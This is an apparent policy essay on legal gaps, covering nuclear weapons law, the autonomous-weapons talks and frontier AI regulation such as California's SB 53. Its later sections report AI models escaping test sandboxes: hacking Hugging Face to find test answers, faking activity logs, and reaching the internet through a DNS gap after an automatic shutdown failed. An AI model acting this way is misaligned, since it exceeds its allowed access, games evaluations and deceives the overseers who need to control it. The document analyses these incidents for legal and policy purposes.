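The International Court of Justice has considered reverse implication directly. In the 1990s the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. No treaty banned their use everywhere, so opponents of the weapons relied mainly on international humanitarian law and on older bans on poison.

The Court's advisory opinion of July 1996 partly accepted the inference that a request for a new rule implies that no such rule exists yet. It noted that governments had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, such as those on biological and chemical weapons, and found no such treaty on using nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had also asked every year for a convention prohibiting their use. The Court took these requests as a sign that many governments wanted to take the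 further step of a specific ban, but it did not accept that customary law already contained one. Decades of asking for a new rule had therefore done little to help opponents of nuclear weapons in court.

The Court rejected a stronger form of the inference, that the general principles of IHL did not cover nuclear weapons because the governments that revised the laws of war in 1949 and 1977 had left those weapons aside. It said that the principles apply to all weapons, including future ones, and cited the Martens clause in support. All the judges agreed that any use of nuclear weapons would have to comply with IHL.

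The judges split seven to seven on the conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but that it could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. The opinion suggests that reverse implication is most damaging to claims that a specific ban already exists. It did much less harm to the general principles, which applied without naming the weapon.

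### The "legal gap" and the ban treaty

In December 2014, at a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap" for prohibiting and eliminating them. Eventually, 127 countries endorsed the pledge. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons, but it requires the five recognised nuclear powers only to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. Several American allies replied that this duty was enough and that there was no gap.

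The phrase was awkward for lawyers who believed that any use of nuclear weapons was already illegal, since an opponent could quote "gap" as a concession. The resulting Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons avoids the problem by restating the old law first. Its preamble records the view that any use of these weapons would violate IHL, which goes further than the Court did. The treaty then adds bans on developing, possessing and threatening to use them. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty. It took effect in 2021, and more than seventy countries have joined, none of which has nuclear weapons.

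Nuclear-armed governments and their allies said that the ban would weaken the NPT. They feared that countries might treat the ban as an alternative. They also objected to its savings clause, which protects obligations under earlier treaties only where these are "consistent" with the ban. This wording seems to give the ban priority over the NPT if the two conflict. A more technical complaint was that the ban requires members without nuclear weapons to keep the inspection agreements they already have, but does not require them to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency developed after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme.

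These arguments persuaded some sympathetic governments, though not always by themselves. Sweden voted for the ban in 2017 but decided in 2019 not to sign it, after an official inquiry raised concerns about the NPT and about Sweden's military cooperation with NATO countries.

There is little sign so far that the ban has weakened the NPT. No country has left the NPT in favour of the ban, and the ban's preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. The number of countries with an Additional Protocol in force has continued to rise since 2017. The NPT's members failed to agree on a final document at their 2022 review conference, but the immediate cause was Russia's objection to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian troops had occupied. They had also failed in 2015, before the ban existed, over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in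 the Middle East.

The ban may have worsened relations among the NPT's members, which would be hard to measure. But countries without nuclear weapons were already angry at the slow pace of disarmament, and they wrote the ban in large part because of that anger. The nuclear powers also haven't gained much from reverse implication. When the ban was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that it would not change their legal obligations, so their position remained the one they had defended in court in the 1990s.

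## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of debate over existing law

In November 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons type by type, agreed to discuss weapons that pick their own targets. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of government experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. Almost no one in these talks has claimed that such weapons fall outside the law. In 2019, the CCW's members reaffirmed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to them, and the debate since then has been about whether IHL is enough.

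### What the law already requires

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone switches it on. Its sensors compare what they detect with a stored profile, such as the shape and heat of a type of tank. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), uses a similar definition. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, along with the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. In most current uses the target is a military object such as a missile or a radar, and a person watches and can stop the attack.

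Four duties under IHL matter most:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or at soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Proportionality: as with cluster munitions, the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: they must do everything feasible to check their targets, reduce harm to civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
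- Weapons review: a government that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether the law would forbid its use.

### The case that these duties are enough

The United States and Russia have defended the view that existing law already bans any weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and that other autonomous weapons need no special ban. The United States restated its case on 4 November 2026, arguing that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference papers. The Americans preferred a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. Russia told the talks that existing international humanitarian law already governs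 these weapons, according to the legal news service JURIST. Some lawyers also fear that a treaty banning only certain autonomous weapons would imply that the rest are legal.

The claim that autonomous weapons can protect civilians is plausible for some weapons. A gun that shoots down a missile within seconds protects everyone nearby, and few supporters of a treaty want to ban it. But good results from a careful army do not establish what a careless army is allowed to do.

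The history of landmine rules gives some support to the American worry about slow treaties. CCW members restricted landmines in 1980, soon found the rules too weak, and did not finish amending them until 1996. But the same history also counts against the view that general duties are enough. Distinction and proportionality had always applied to landmines, yet in 1997 most governments decided that they had to ban anti-personnel mines.

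Defenders of existing law rely most on the duty to review weapons, because the review happens before anyone is hurt. However, each government reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results secret. Reviewers must also be able to predict what a weapon will do. If it keeps learning after they approve it, it is no longer the same weapon they approved, and the ICRC argues that they must review it again.

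### How the Red Cross came to want a treaty

The ICRC's opinion matters because it more often asks governments to obey IHL than to add to it. From 2015 it urged them to agree on limits to autonomy in weapons but did not say what legal form the limits should take. In a 2020 study with the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, it still said the limits could be new rules, standards or best practices.

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for legally binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its main arguments were that users would struggle to anticipate and limit the weapons' effects, that this endangered civilians and soldiers and made it hard to comply with international humanitarian law, and that letting sensors and software replace human decisions about life and death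 was ethically unacceptable. The ICRC also pointed to military interest in using the weapons against more kinds of target, over larger areas, with less supervision. It was therefore responding mainly to a forecast, without the kind of casualty data that campaigners had assembled on cluster munitions.

The ICRC makes the legal argument much more fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025). It argues that existing law already forbids unpredictable weapons. A commander who cannot understand, predict and explain what a weapon will do cannot aim it at a specific military objective, so using it amounts to "blind firing". The ICRC thinks many weapons that rely on machine learning, and some swarms, would probably fail this test.

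A sceptic could fairly ask why anyone needs a treaty against something already illegal. The ICRC answers that governments "hold different views" about what existing law requires of these weapons, and that a treaty would record a common understanding.

The proposed ban on targeting people is different because the ICRC does not claim that existing law forbids every such attack, only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations. A soldier's legal status can change in seconds if he is wounded or surrenders, and sensors may not distinguish a man laying down his rifle from one about to fire it. Better software might reduce that risk. By this reasoning, a ban would lead to more deaths if machines someday recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do.

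Supporters of the ethical objection hold that any decision to kill a person should be made by a person, however accurate the machine. The ICRC gives this as a reason for new rules but leaves it out of the 2025 paper's legal analysis. Critics can reply that killing someone with an artillery shell is no more respectful of the victim, and IHL permits artillery. Data on accuracy cannot settle this dispute. Governments can only decide whether they want the law to keep decisions to kill in human hands, and if they do, the existing rules have a purpose gap.

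### A targeting scenario

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy supply trucks on a twelve-kilometre stretch of road. She can launch ten drones that circle for six hours and dive on anything with the shape and heat of an army truck. At dawn only army trucks are using the road, but refugees may start to flee along it in similar vehicles. If they do, her staff expect about one drone in ten to hit a civilian truck.

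On the ICRC's reading, she may not launch. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, because no human makes a decision after that. She must therefore judge at dawn every strike that could happen in the next six hours. If she can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, the attack is indiscriminate, and no military advantage can justify it.

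Another military lawyer could agree that IHL governs every step and still approve the launch. He might treat the expected error like the drift of an artillery shell, as a risk to civilians that the commander must weigh under proportionality. He might also weigh all ten strikes together. Ten trucks may be worth little, but destroying them could close the road for a day and decide a battle, which would make the same number of expected civilian deaths easier to call proportionate. Ten governments have formally declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this only for strikes that belong together, such as those on one air-defence system. Two of the ten governments, Belgium and New Zealand, want a treaty, so this disagreement does not simply divide supporters of a treaty from opponents.

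The two lawyers would also disagree about precautions. The commander must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian, but only as far as feasible. If the drones have no radio link, because the enemy would jam it, she cannot recall them. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse her from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. Without a principle like this, a manufacturer could reduce the commander's duty by leaving out the radio.

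Now suppose a driver climbs out and waves a white cloth. Some governments, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. A programmer would have to pick one meaning, and the drone might not detect the cloth.

IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but nobody can be sure what it requires, so this is the milder kind of coverage gap. Governments could in principle close most of that gap by agreeing on an interpretation, as the United States proposes. A voluntary document would help armies that want guidance but do less to restrain a government that prefers the looser reading.

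### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty often point to the ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, which CCW members adopted as a protocol in October 1995. A Chinese company had been offering such a laser at arms fairs, but no army had used one widely in battle. The ICRC regards such early bans as the most successful, because they prevent the suffering and no army has to give up a weapon it relies on. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026.

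The protocol on blinding lasers is also an example of a new rule that settled a disagreement about an old one. International humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and opponents of the lasers argued that this covered blinding someone for life. American military lawyers had concluded in 1988 that using lasers against soldiers was lawful, partly because the law allowed armies to kill the same soldiers. The Pentagon gave up blinding lasers in September 1995, a few weeks before governments adopted the protocol. Without it, governments might have taken much longer to agree on how the general rule applied to these lasers.

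But the comparison fails in some important ways. The protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently and leaves alone the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy is a way of operating that designers can add to almost any weapon, sometimes with a software update. Permanent blindness is the same injury in a desert or a city, but the danger from a drone that hunts trucks depends heavily on who else is on the road. Armies also lost little by giving up blinding lasers. They would lose much more by giving up autonomy, which helps them respond faster than people can and keep fighting when the enemy jams their radios.

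The ICRC's proposal addresses part of this objection by banning only weapons that target people. The 1997 landmine treaty made the same distinction, and anti-vehicle mines are still legal. This limit makes the rule easier to define, but an inspector with a captured drone might still struggle to tell whether its software would have attacked a person.

### What battlefield use has changed

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had been used against retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. It did not establish that any drone had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator always had to approve an attack.

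Evidence from later wars is often just as unclear. Many drones in Ukraine can steer themselves through the last part of an attack after a pilot picks the target. The ICRC does not count these as autonomous weapons, and the group of government experts also excludes weapons if a person chooses the specific target and the time of the attack. The ICRC's definition also excludes software that suggests targets to officers, which Israel has used in Gaza. So when Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, cites "AI in the targeting cycle" as evidence of urgency, it includes systems that the proposed rules might not cover.

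The reports have made it harder to argue that the technology is too speculative to regulate. But an army that has found autonomy useful against jamming also has more to lose from a ban. The reports are much weaker evidence that IHL is inadequate. If a drone kills fleeing civilians, its user may have broken existing law, and outsiders rarely get the software records that would show what happened. The best evidence of a gap would be a documented strike that harmed civilians in a way IHL is meant to prevent, but that the attacker's lawyers could still plausibly defend as legal.

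### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group failed to agree on a report in 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. Two years later, the CCW's members gave it the narrower task of writing "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a preparatory meeting (UN transcript, 2026).

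The report calls for responsible human command, suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to switch weapons off where feasible. It also states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the group left out much that treaty supporters wanted. The ICRC (2026) had endorsed prohibitions in the July draft. It later complained that the group had mostly restated general principles and had dropped a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support. According to the peace organisation WILPF, Belgium had warned before the final session against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

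The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with three main proposals for what the experts should do next.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
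| Proposal in the conference documents | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Support for a treaty was broad, though the published figures measure different things. In October a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST makes the weaker claim that the same 98 were "supporting or open to" negotiating one. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International, reports that about 100 states back binding rules, so the campaign's figure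 was roughly right.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the text changed behind closed doors. By Thursday evening, a draft mandate for a protocol included a new sentence suggesting that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". This affected what a treaty could contain. Governments could present a ban on unpredictable weapons as a clarification, since the ICRC thinks IHL already implies one, but they could hardly do the same with a ban on targeting people, which goes further than anything they agree the law now requires.

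On Friday and into the night, supporters of a treaty gave up one word after another. "Protocol" became "instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

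Under the final mandate, the experts must draw up an instrument by consensus that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how to implement it. They will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing, and recommend in 2028 whether governments should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Their next session starts on 1 March 2027.

Løvold favours a treaty, and his account is the main source for who objected to which word, because the final document names no objectors. Farge (2026) supports the outline of his account, reporting for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome. But Løvold's description of an instrument with "no clear content" is too harsh. The old mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while the new one requires the experts to write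 the instrument itself and address its legal status. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That is generous, and headlines about new rules within two years overstated the mandate, because the experts could meet every deadline and still recommend nothing binding.

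### Persuasion and the veto

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single government can block a decision. The failure to start treaty negotiations therefore provides almost no evidence of how many experts think existing law is enough. The result could have been the same if 127 of the 128 members had been convinced that it was not enough. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, and no legal argument made in Geneva could have changed that.

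The large majorities also don't measure expert opinion, because diplomats vote as their governments tell them. A country with no autonomous weapons gives up little by supporting a ban. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) noted that the reluctant countries were the ones with the technology. They have more to lose and probably also know more about what the weapons can do, so it is hard to tell whether self-interest or knowledge explains their reluctance.

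Changes of position are more informative, especially when they require a sacrifice. In September 2025, 42 governments called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project close to the campaign. France, Germany and Italy, which all make advanced weapons, were among the countries behind the working paper that repeated the 2025 statement (Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, 2025). But a government can be ready to negotiate without being convinced that the result should be binding. The ICRC's change of position in 2021 is better evidence of a change in legal opinion, because the ICRC has no weapons to protect and had left the question open for six years.

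Consensus makes the agreed passages more informative. The United States and Russia could have blocked the September report, so even the strongest opponents of a treaty were willing to accept its statement that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The absence of bans from the report shows only that at least one state objected to them.

Supporters of a treaty have ways around the veto. In a briefing written before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that a majority of CCW members, at least 65, can convene a conference to negotiate a protocol. This might not avoid the veto, because the convention requires new protocols to be adopted "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Governments could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. No country could veto that treaty, but it would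 bind only the countries that joined, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

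## How far existing law reaches frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models reached hundreds of millions of users while lawmakers were still deciding whether to write rules for them, so courts and agencies had to start with existing laws. Those laws work fairly well when a company sells a product that hurts an identifiable customer, but much less well when something goes wrong inside a laboratory, before there is a product or a customer.

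### What existing law already does

In April 2023, four US agencies that enforce laws on consumer protection, consumer finance, job discrimination and civil rights said jointly that their existing powers covered automated systems like any other business practice. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

Courts have mostly agreed that existing law applies to AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant bring discrimination claims against a company that sells screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers'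 agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability and negligence claims against the maker of a chatbot that her fourteen-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. The parties settled, so no appeal court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product. Computer-crime law is easier to apply, because breaking into a bank's computers with an AI model is the same offence as doing it with any other tool.

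The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, wants lawmakers to look for gaps in existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety before they write a new one for AI. In an interim report in August 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, similarly recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It asked the government to pause its plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI until reviews of existing law had identified the gaps. The government dropped the plan that December.

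Liability law also has strengths that a special statute may lack. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Jury awards have no such general limit. Negligence law applies to companies of any size, whereas SB 53 covers only developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. In a lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can also demand internal emails that no regulator has requested.

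But the 2023 statement depended on the agencies' willingness to act on it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to claims of unintended discrimination, a common complaint about hiring and lending software. The statutes stayed the same, but rejected applicants had to rely more on private lawyers and the states. A change of government could weaken enforcement of a new AI statute just as easily, so this is a better argument for having several enforcers than for replacing the old laws.

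### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

State governments are now testing how far existing laws reach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

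An allegation that a company presented an unsafe product as safe fits ordinary laws against deceptive trade practices, so the states didn't need an AI statute to make it. If they win, they will have shown that those laws can punish a chatbot company and perhaps force it to change its product. A loss would have to be interpreted as carefully as the failed computer-crime prosecutions. It could mean that existing law doesn't cover what a chatbot writes, or only that the states had too little proof that ChatGPT contributed to a death. OpenAI could also try to invoke Section 230, but that covers what other people post, and ChatGPT writes its own replies.

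These suits concern a released product and people who say it has already caused harm. Even a complete victory for the states would not settle what a company must do while training a model.

### Where liability runs out

A company can pay damages only up to the value of its assets and insurance. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Somewhere above that threshold, damages exceed what the company can pay, so further harm costs it nothing extra and the threat of a lawsuit no longer deters it from risking that harm. This is a purpose gap in liability law, which is supposed both to compensate victims and to encourage care.

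In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a small injury that could easily have been a huge one, courts should award punitive damages that reflect the larger harm that was risked. The proposal would improve deterrence, but courts could apply it only after such an injury, and judges would have to be willing to stretch the usual limits on punitive damages.

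An incident in July 2026 exposed a second limit. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off and no direct internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. They had reasoned that the company might be storing the answers to their test. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done this, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

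That act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this break-in. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. A court could close some of this gap by reinterpreting existing law. It might compare testing a model's hacking ability to blasting with dynamite, for which courts impose strict liability. No court has yet done so for AI, and a developer planning such a test can't know whether one will.

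People also cannot sue over something they don't know about. Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, when OpenAI let outside researchers study the July attack, it limited them to eighteen days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

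The last limit is that no American agency has a general mandate to inspect frontier models before release, though the federal government used export-control law in a June 2026 order to Anthropic. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53 but cannot order a company to stop a training run.

### The model that got out in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was working in a training environment that should have kept it off the internet. While trying to answer a research question, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within fifteen minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours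 until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models. It abandoned that training run and planned a new one. A month later, it decided to end all internet access during frontier training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Liability law barely applied here, because nobody is known to have suffered any harm. The chatbot's operator might have objected to an uninvited user, but California's highest court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer or impair its use. The federal hacking law requires an intent to break in, and a chatbot that accepts questions from the public is hardly off limits.

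Under SB 53, a developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one clause applies even without them. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

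OpenAI was training the model rather than testing it for deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. But sending data through an unguarded channel is not clearly deceptive, and OpenAI's monitor noticed it quickly. A question to a chatbot is also weak evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer arguing that the incident qualified could point out that the statute lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer" as one way a catastrophe could happen. If the incident did qualify, the report was due by 5 October.

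California officials had already read the definition narrowly in the July case. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED attributes this partly to the exception for evaluations, but that exception covers only tests meant to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The research organisation METR found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. The officials probably have a stronger argument that the attack did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, though people could reasonably disagree about that too.

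SB 53 also imposes duties that apply even without an incident. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that circumvent oversight. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk. These duties come closest to covering the September episode, although the statute does not define "internal use" and a company might argue that training does not count. If OpenAI had committed in its framework to a working automatic shutdown, the shutdown's failure could be a breach.

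The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to companies outside Europe if they sell their models there. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must assess and reduce that risk, including risk that arises during development, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that have not reached the market. The Commission interprets the duties as applying from the start of training if the company later sells the model, so they probably would not cover a training run that OpenAI abandoned.

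| Rule | Who owed what | Did it apply on 20 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability | OpenAI, compensation to anyone it injured | No known injury |
| Federal hacking law | Anyone, not to enter computers intentionally without authorisation | Probably not |
| SB 53, incident reports | OpenAI, a report to the state within 15 days | Doubtful |
| SB 53, safety framework | Large developers, to follow their own published framework at all times | Yes, if training is "internal use"; breach depends on the framework's wording |
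| EU AI Act | Providers of models on the EU market, risk management and incident reports | Probably not, for an abandoned research model |

Nobody was hurt in this case, and OpenAI stopped the run, told the public within about a week and paused its own work. A defender of existing law could fairly say that the system worked. But OpenAI chose to do most of this, and another company could have fixed the filter and kept quiet. Information about the failed shutdown is also useful to every other developer, and aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

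### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

In 2024 California considered a more demanding bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep a means of shutting the models down, and hire outside auditors every year. Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* notes that the bill also had larger penalties than SB 53 and would have required developers to prevent others from misusing their models.

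Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill imposed stringent standards without adequately accounting for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice.

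*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would disclose how they manage risk and outsiders would have the means to check. According to *California takes another crack at regulating AI*, the report's experts thought the case for worrying about AI's contribution to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had grown stronger since their March draft. Much of the new evidence came from the developers. In a California Senate press release, Wiener's office cited "concerning capability jumps" in reports by companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

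Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The new evidence probably helped, but the bill had changed more than his position had. It dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement, and it set no technical standard. Companies had already voluntarily promised to test their models and publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 turned those promises into legal duties. The legislature therefore had to show only that soft law was working unevenly, and it found that some developers were not reporting consistently. Newsom's objection to regulating by size cannot explain his change of position, because SB 53 also starts from the amount of computing used in training. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

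Supporters of California's law saw its limited demands as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for requiring disclosure instead of imposing approvals and technical requirements, because later rules can then respond to demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the law as a way out of a timing dilemma much like Collingridge's, because the state first requires companies to produce evidence that can inform later rules. This approach is sensible as long as the reporting rules cover the important events.

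In July 2026 they didn't, partly because of how the law was drafted. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened the bill after industry lobbying and narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. Traces of this remain in the enacted text, where the chapter on whistleblowers counts the theft of a model as a critical safety incident if it leads to the loss of property, but the chapter on reporting counts it only if someone dies or is injured.

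### California's second thoughts

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack, and Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it would have started building up compulsory audits. They are probably right that the state would have had more information. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, since the models used a software flaw nobody knew about. A duty to maintain a shutdown system would not have guaranteed that the system worked in September, although an auditor might have insisted on testing it.

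Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before the July attack led it to ask for a stronger version. California's attorney general was investigating the company, which gave it reasons to look cooperative.

Some complaints about SB 53 are that companies have broken it, not that it has gaps. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is true, the law already forbids it and the attorney general can sue. But he would first have to find out, and ARI had warned in 2025 that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and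 its own suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

On 9 September Newsom signed two laws meant to build up independent checking. One sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The state has until January 2029 to set up the register. Nine days later he ordered agencies to write new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

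The resulting proposals came out on 18 November. They would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing from training to deployment, widen incident reporting, and allow officials to order an emergency shutdown. Officials could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justifies the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms. The legislature would still have to act on most of these recommendations.

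### New York, Illinois and the EU

Other states have largely followed California. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a wider definition of a reportable incident. It covered some events that showed an increased risk of serious harm, such as a model acting on its own or a critical failure of safety controls, even if nobody had been hurt. The September episode would have fit that definition much more easily. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The signed act still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and takes effect in January 2027.

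Illinois has enacted a frontier law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That similarity makes compliance cheaper for companies, but states that copy California's text can also copy any weakness in its approach.

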